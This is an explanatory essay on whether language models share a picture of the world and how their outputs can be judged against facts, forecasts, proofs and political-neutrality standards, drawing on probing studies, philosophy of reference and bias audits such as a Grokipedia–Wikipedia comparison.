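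The noise term implies that models should agree less about rare things. Language models and text-embedding models did agree less about rare English words than about common ones. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt f$, where $f$ is the word's frequency, so it was about twice as large for a word a quarter as common. Any convergence is therefore likely to be weakest for rare things. These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest models.

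### One world or one web?

Models could share a coarse picture because they all learn about the same world, or because their developers train them on largely the same web pages. Open corpora overlap so much that even their mix of political content is similar. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either has learned about anything beyond the text.

Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence, because a model trained only on images was not trained on any of the text. Huh and colleagues give colour as an example. Language models place colours in roughly the arrangement that people perceive, and counting which colours occur together in photographs gives a similar arrangement.

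But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and both kinds of data come largely from the internet. Koepke and colleagues say this overlap would be expected to produce the broad agreement they found. If photographs and articles both mostly show nurses as women, vision and language models will share that association. Huh and colleagues accept a version of this point. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reproduce them more accurately.

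If models agreed only because they were approaching the truth, their mistakes should have little in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
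| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies a shared-error rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistakes on a question fall on one wrong option, 20% on another and 10% on the last, two independent test-takers who both get it wrong will agree 54% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link with accuracy, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. The results therefore don't show that shared training text causes the shared errors.

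A second model's agreement is not independent confirmation, because both models can make the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, because every firm should rank unsuitable applicants low.

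Models can also converge on a common falsehood, such as the arithmetic rule that Krestnikov's small models preferred. Two models trained on separate documents that repeat the same false rule would probably both learn it.

### Maps of space and time

Geography is a good test of whether text can teach a model about the world, because places have known positions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map from the Llama 2 models. They recorded the internal vector $h$ for the name of each place and fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude from it:

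$$(\text{latitude},\text{longitude})\approx Wh+b$$

The probes recovered the positions of places, and similar probes recovered the dates of events. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity depended on location or date, and altered these neurons to check that the model used this information. They called the representations of space and time basic ingredients of a world model, but not a "dynamic causal world model" in themselves.

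A probe can find a correlation that plays no part in how a model works. *More than Correlation* (2023) examined this possibility in two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Linear probes again placed major cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan on a map. Probes trained with a loss based on geographic distance had low errors on places outside their training data and produced a more accurate map.

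These results show that text contains a great deal of information about where places are, and that models retain it. It is less clear what the models' vectors represent. The researchers supplied the true coordinates when they fitted the probes, so a model that has learned only which names occur together might also yield a good map if writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this a general objection to the Platonic hypothesis. They argue that similarity between models doesn't settle what their representations are about, and use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to explain why. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, so that the system is wrong about the horse, or it might represent "a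 dog, or a horse in poor light", so that it is never wrong. The correlation between the state and what the system sees is consistent with both descriptions, and finding the same state in a second system wouldn't help to choose between them.

Some philosophers hold that what an internal state represents depends on its function. If a system uses a state to respond to dogs, activating that state for a horse is an error. Older versions of this theory derive function from evolution, and language models did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to come from learning or design. On that view, a language model could have genuine representations, and researchers would identify them by studying how the rest of the model uses each internal state.

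Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to the stronger claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. They say the present evidence supports only the conclusion that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Altering a model's internal map would be a more direct test than comparing it with another model's. If researchers shifted the position of Paris on the map and the model's answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring cities changed consistently, that would be evidence that the model uses the vector for Paris as a location and not merely as a record of which words appear near "Paris".

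## Is there an objective standard against which a model's outputs can be judged?

Some questions have an objective standard, meaning one that doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint, and others don't. If a model is asked how many people moved to Germany in 2024, we can check its answer against official records. If it is asked whether more will move there in 2027, it has to make a forecast, which we can check against later records. Whether Germany should admit more people is a question of value, and no record can settle it for everyone.

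People who judge a model's answer may have evidence that the model never had. For example, a birth certificate can show that a model has someone's birthday wrong, even if the model has only processed text. People's ability to check an answer therefore doesn't depend on what the model could learn in training.

### The case that a model has only text

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that a language model has no reference point beyond its corpus. It separates the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which links the form to what a speaker wants to convey, usually something about the world outside language. A model trained only to predict text has access only to the form.

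In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, the octopus can only offer vague praise because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with an object. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful reply. Bender and Koller argue that more messages wouldn't help, because people constantly have new things to talk about.

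They gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants do far better, partly because people have written so much about bears, sticks and knots. Text evidently contains more information about the world than the story suggests, as the maps recovered from Llama 2 also show. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because next-token prediction never tests whether a sentence is true. A model can therefore learn a consistent error as readily as a truth, as Krestnikov's small models did.

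Resnik extends the point to bias. To predict human text well, a language model has to capture much of what produced it, including grammar and everyday physics but also stereotypes and misinformation. If a model can infer people's knowledge from their words, we should expect it to infer their prejudices too.

Resnik defines harmful bias by comparing two distributions over a model's outputs. One uses everything the model represents about the input, and the other leaves out information that it would be wrong to use, such as a person's race. The further apart they are, the more the model relies on that information. (The published formula inverts this distance, which would give the highest score to a model that ignores race completely, so Resnik presumably means the distance itself.) Somebody has to decide which information is wrong to use. The training corpus contains many conflicting opinions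 about this, and the training loss does not favor the better ones.

Poibeau (2024), in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, argues that people have no objective standard for judging a model's outputs, because the norms they would measure bias against differ between cultures and political groups. For example, Americans and Europeans disagree about the limits of free expression, and a link between gender and occupation that looks like a clear bias in one country may not in another. "Debiasing" a model therefore replaces one point of view with another.

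Poibeau's conclusion applies only to opinions, tastes and preferences, not to facts such as dates or distances. Poibeau also wants developers to eliminate biases that break the law, but only to reduce those that reflect opinion. The law therefore provides a standard for judging some outputs, although it differs between countries.

### Can a model's words refer to things?

If a model's words don't refer to anything, its sentences are neither true nor false, and they can't be judged for accuracy. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply to this worry with externalism, the view in philosophy of language that a word's reference depends on the history of its use in a community, and that a speaker can use a word to refer to something while knowing very little about it.

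Suppose Luke reads one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats the claim in a text message. His only substantial belief about Peano actually describes Kurt Gödel, who did prove it, but the message is still about Peano, which is why it is wrong. It is about Peano because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it would not be about anyone, because they have no such connection to him.

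A language model gets the name from the same kind of source. Its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it. They don't claim to have proved this. They think the answer depends on whether a model counts as part of the linguistic community.

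Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use it as others do. In an example they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Intentions also settle ambiguity. If a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether they mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model trained to predict tokens has no such intention, and that it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases.

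The two uses of "bat" share a vector only in the model's first layer. Later layers change the vector according to the surrounding words, so the two uses end up with different vectors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a different vector is still not an intention.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, combines two accounts of how a model's words could refer to things. Some words, such as those for colours, could refer because the relations among the model's concepts match the relations among the things they stand for. Others, such as proper names, could refer through the chain of people who used them. Søgaard rejects the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer. On that view, if feedback happened to leave a model's parameters unchanged, two identical models would differ in whether their words meant anything.

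This dispute matters less for judging answers than it might seem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs, because readers can interpret and check the sentences. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference only determines what would make a sentence true, so a sentence can refer to someone and still be false, just as Luke's message refers to Peano but is false.

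### Do models encode which statements are true?

Internal representations that separate true statements from false ones might provide a partial standard for judging a model's outputs. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and it distinguished true from false statements about which languages people speak with over 95% accuracy. The distinction also affected the model's answers. When a prompt began with two true sentences, the correct answer to the next one was more than four times as likely as when it began with two false ones. After false sentences, shifting the representations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

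Such a classifier may be detecting wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing published results from Marks and Tegmark with predictions based on wording alone. A classifier trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another was right about 97% of statements about Spanish translations, while the predictions from wording were right about 49%. But a classifier trained only on "larger than" statements was right about just 7% of "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% in one with 70 billion, which is little better than guessing.

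Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for a signal of truth at every layer of four models. In their main model, which has 32 layers, a classifier trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified nearly all statements containing "not", and it handled them well only from the middle layers onwards. It also generalised poorly to statements that require several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. They conclude that the signal is reliable mainly for recalling facts. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the directions for correct answers to different tasks are nearly at right angles, which explains why a classifier trained on one task fails on another.

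Another objection is that the signal reflects what a certain type of speaker would say. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that reliable sources are similar in style and in the facts they accept, and that models learn to recognise them as a group. Before the model Alpaca began answering a question, the researchers could predict somewhat better than chance whether its answer would be truthful.

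After Alpaca was fine-tuned on truthful answers to questions that tend to attract misconceptions, human raters judged 58% of its answers to unrelated questions of the same kind to be truthful, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the share to 7%. The training examples didn't contain the facts needed for the test, so the training seems to have changed which kind of source the model imitated. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is the right answer to many of these questions.

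Joshi and colleagues tested whether the corpus causes this by training small models on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false interpretation. When some authors were reliable on every operator and others on none, a classifier could predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be true, even for operators left out of the classifier's training. This was harder when different authors were reliable on different operators.

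Ravfogel and colleagues obtained a truth signal without any differences in style, so a model doesn't need stylistic cues to develop one. But their signal still depended on which statements were common and appeared together in training. With or without stylistic cues, if the most reliable sources share a mistake, a model would probably encode it as true. Researchers could test this with claims that reputable sources accepted when the corpus was collected and have since corrected.

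### Training against an outside checker

When a program can check a model's answers, training has a standard that doesn't depend on how often people have written something. The program compares an answer with a known result, runs it as code or tests each step of a proof. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers that pass.

The formula for the optimum in preference optimisation shows how strongly this can override the corpus. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 70% and the right one 30%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the right answer become:

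$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times e^{1/0.1}\approx 9{,}400 \text{ to } 1$$

The model has to produce the right answer at least occasionally, or the checker has nothing to reward. Bender and Koller's argument allows for training with a checker. They accept that unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input, could provide partial grounding for a programming language, as long as the developers equip the model to use them.

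The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model can go far beyond its training data when its output can be checked. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. No training text contained a proof, because mathematicians had failed to find one since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

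*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until near the end, so the proof was not the model's work alone. But readers can know that the proof is correct without trusting Alpöge or Claude, or asking whether Claude's words refer to anything, because Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the Riemann hypothesis, which is a much smaller task than reading the proof.

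Few factual questions have a fully reliable check. The year a bridge opened, for example, can be checked against a record, but the record may be wrong or missing. It is still a useful reference point, because it came from the event rather than the model's training text, and other evidence can correct it. On factual questions, then, a model has a partial reference point beyond text, which is strongest where training included a check on the answers. People judging the model's answers have a better one wherever a record, a measurement or a proof exists.

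### Judging forecasts

When a model makes a genuine forecast, its corpus can't contain the answer, because the event has not yet happened. The outcome later provides a standard that is independent of the text. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2$$

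Lower scores are better. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency $f$, always forecasting a probability of $p$ gives an average score of $f(1-p)^2+(1-f)p^2$, which is lowest when $p=f$. If 70 of 100 such events happen, a model that gave each one a probability of 70% scores 0.21, and a model that gave each one 95% scores 0.27. The overconfident model scores worse, although both models gave every event a probability above 50%.

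Cross-entropy loss also rewards honest probabilities, but in pre-training it compares them with what people wrote, whereas a forecasting score compares them with what happened. Judging a model by its forecasts takes many questions, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was good. Each question also has to be precise enough for people who disagree about the subject to agree on the outcome, such as "Will more people move to Germany in 2027 than in 2024?" rather than "Will migration get out of control?" When someone asks for a forecast, the only evidence of its quality is the model's record on earlier questions.

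### Building a standard for questions of value

Poibeau's argument is strongest for questions such as whether Germany should admit more migrants. No later event will show which answer is right, and every proposed standard depends on a judgement about what matters. People can still choose a standard, state it openly and measure answers against it.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can achieve it fully, because the political centre is a position too, declining to take sides tends to help the stronger side, and even the case for neutrality relies on particular values, such as tolerance. But neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they propose eight ways to approximate it and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

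| Approximation | How it works | Rated as lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets much the same answer | User control |
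| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their views | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different views | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality comes out best in this table, but a model that gave everyone the same one-sided answer would satisfy it. Reasonable pluralism avoids that problem but needs a rule for deciding which views are reasonable.

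*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test that could be run as a survey. People on each side of a dispute read an answer and report whether it fairly includes their view among others. They don't have to agree with the whole answer. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal across all sides, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. Even the best answer may get low approval on the most heated subjects. Stray suggests the rate might be only 20% on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

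The idea of equal approval comes from Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. As Stray quotes the policy, an article is fair in practice if all the main participants in a dispute can agree that it presents their views accurately. Under the policy, editors should also give views space in proportion to their prominence. Equal approval can conflict with this proportionality, and with using a surveyed population as the standard.

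Suppose 80% of adults in a hypothetical country oppose lowering the voting age to 16 and 20% support it. Answer A gives each side space in proportion to its numbers, and answer B gives both sides equal space. Researchers ask people whether each answer is fair to their view.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Space for opponents and supporters | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Difference from the population's views | 0 points | 30 points |
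| Opponents who approve | 90% | 70% |
| Supporters who approve | 35% | 70% |
| Lower approval of the two sides | 35% | 70% |
| Approval in the whole population | 79% | 70% |

Answer A matches the population's spread of views perfectly, while answer B overstates support by 30 points. By maximum equal approval, however, answer B is clearly better. Preference optimisation with raters who represented the population would probably favour answer A, because more people approve of it overall. The two standards rank the answers differently because the population standard gives each person equal weight, while maximum equal approval gives each side equal weight, so no fact about 16-year-olds can settle which answer is better.

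Both standards also require someone to choose whose views count. A survey of German adults about migration leaves out the people who want to move to Germany. For maximum equal approval, someone has to decide which sides exist and which are large or important enough to include. Stray thinks a practical test could handle only about three to five groups.

### The cultural default of a neutral prompt

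A simpler baseline might be the answer a model gives when the prompt mentions no viewpoint. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,000 street photographs from around the world. Three leading models described each photograph once with a neutral prompt and once from the perspective of each of seven world regions, which produced 72,000 descriptions.

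The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors and measured how far each regional description was from the neutral one. For all three models, the perspective of Europe and Northern America was closest to the neutral one, with an average distance of 0.134, about 23% less than the 0.174 average for the other six regions. The same region was closest when the models scored the photographs for qualities such as safety and beauty, and sub-Saharan Africa was furthest. Region affected judgements of wealth and safety the most.

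These distances show how much a regional instruction changes a model's answer, not how people in the region see their streets. A model may exaggerate some regional perspectives more than others, which would also increase those regions' distances. Oceania was one of the two furthest regions in the written descriptions, but Australia and New Zealand were among the closest when the models gave scores, so the pattern is not a simple divide between the West and everywhere else.

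Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with human captions for 1,000 photographs from a volunteer archive of places in Britain and Ireland. Asking for a British perspective moved the descriptions only slightly closer to the human captions, which were much more varied and far less positive. A neutral prompt therefore gives a model's default, which is worth knowing but can't serve as a reference point for measuring other views.

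### Official definitions of neutrality

AI companies and governments have written their own standards. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI lists five kinds of bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side of an issue more fully, amplifying a user's political language, dismissing a user's viewpoint, and refusing political questions without good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) focuses on even-handedness, meaning that requests from opposing sides should get answers of similar depth and quality.

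A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, defines neutrality for language models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma. Supporters of DEI policies would dispute that label, so the order's definition of neutrality includes a position on a contested question.

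Equal treatment is the easiest of these standards to test, because researchers can give a model matching requests about opposing subjects. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used pairs such as socialism and capitalism in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and offered narrower criticisms instead. On a measure of how evenly models frame the two subjects, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47%, the highest of the existing models they tested, and GPT-5.5 scored 38%. A small Qwen model they trained for consistency reached 62%.

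Their second measure, "helpfulness consistency", is the average of scores that a judge gives each answer separately, so it doesn't measure consistency as they describe it. A model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped both. Even a perfect measure of equal treatment would assume that the paired subjects deserve the same treatment. If the evidence against one is stronger, accurate answers will be less symmetrical.

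### An audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopaedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". The researchers then tested whether the ratings depended on the ideology of the politician's party, as scored by experts.

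The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest for Grok. Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties and was less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia favoured politicians from parties that support LGBT equality, but politicians' ideology explained only 6% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 22% for Grokipedia.

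The percentages mean little because the judges had different thresholds for neutrality. Claude rated 25% of all the articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% as neutral. The comparison between the encyclopaedias is more reliable, since each judge applied its own threshold to both and all the judges reached the same conclusion.

The standard could still favour Wikipedia, because Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain the result. The judges may still have learned in training to treat Wikipedia's style as neutral, and no human raters checked their verdicts. The audit is good evidence that Grokipedia departs further than Wikipedia does from Wikipedia's idea of neutrality, but it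 doesn't show that this idea is right.

### Questions that mix facts and values

Many questions combine facts, forecasts and values, and a standard that suits one part can be wrong for another. In Stray's example, someone asks a model about the shape of the Earth. Maximum equal approval could require the model to make a fair case for a flat Earth if enough people believed in it. Stray would usually leave that case out, but would include it for a user who believes the Earth is flat, or if an important policy depended on it.

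That many people hold a belief is a reason to explain it respectfully, but not evidence that it is true. It would be better to apply maximum equal approval only to the parts of a question that evidence can't settle. If the question is whether Germany should admit more migrants, evaluators can check claims about past effects on wages against records, and later test predictions about public finances against outcomes. Surveys of each side can show whether the answer fairly presents the competing values, such as duties to refugees and to existing residents.

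This division is not always clear. Stray points out that an answer containing only true statements can still mislead by leaving out important facts or choosing unusual examples. An answer about migration could pass every factual check while citing figures on crime and none on employment, or the reverse. Which facts belong in the answer depends partly on what people care about, so judging the selection also requires a standard that people have chosen.
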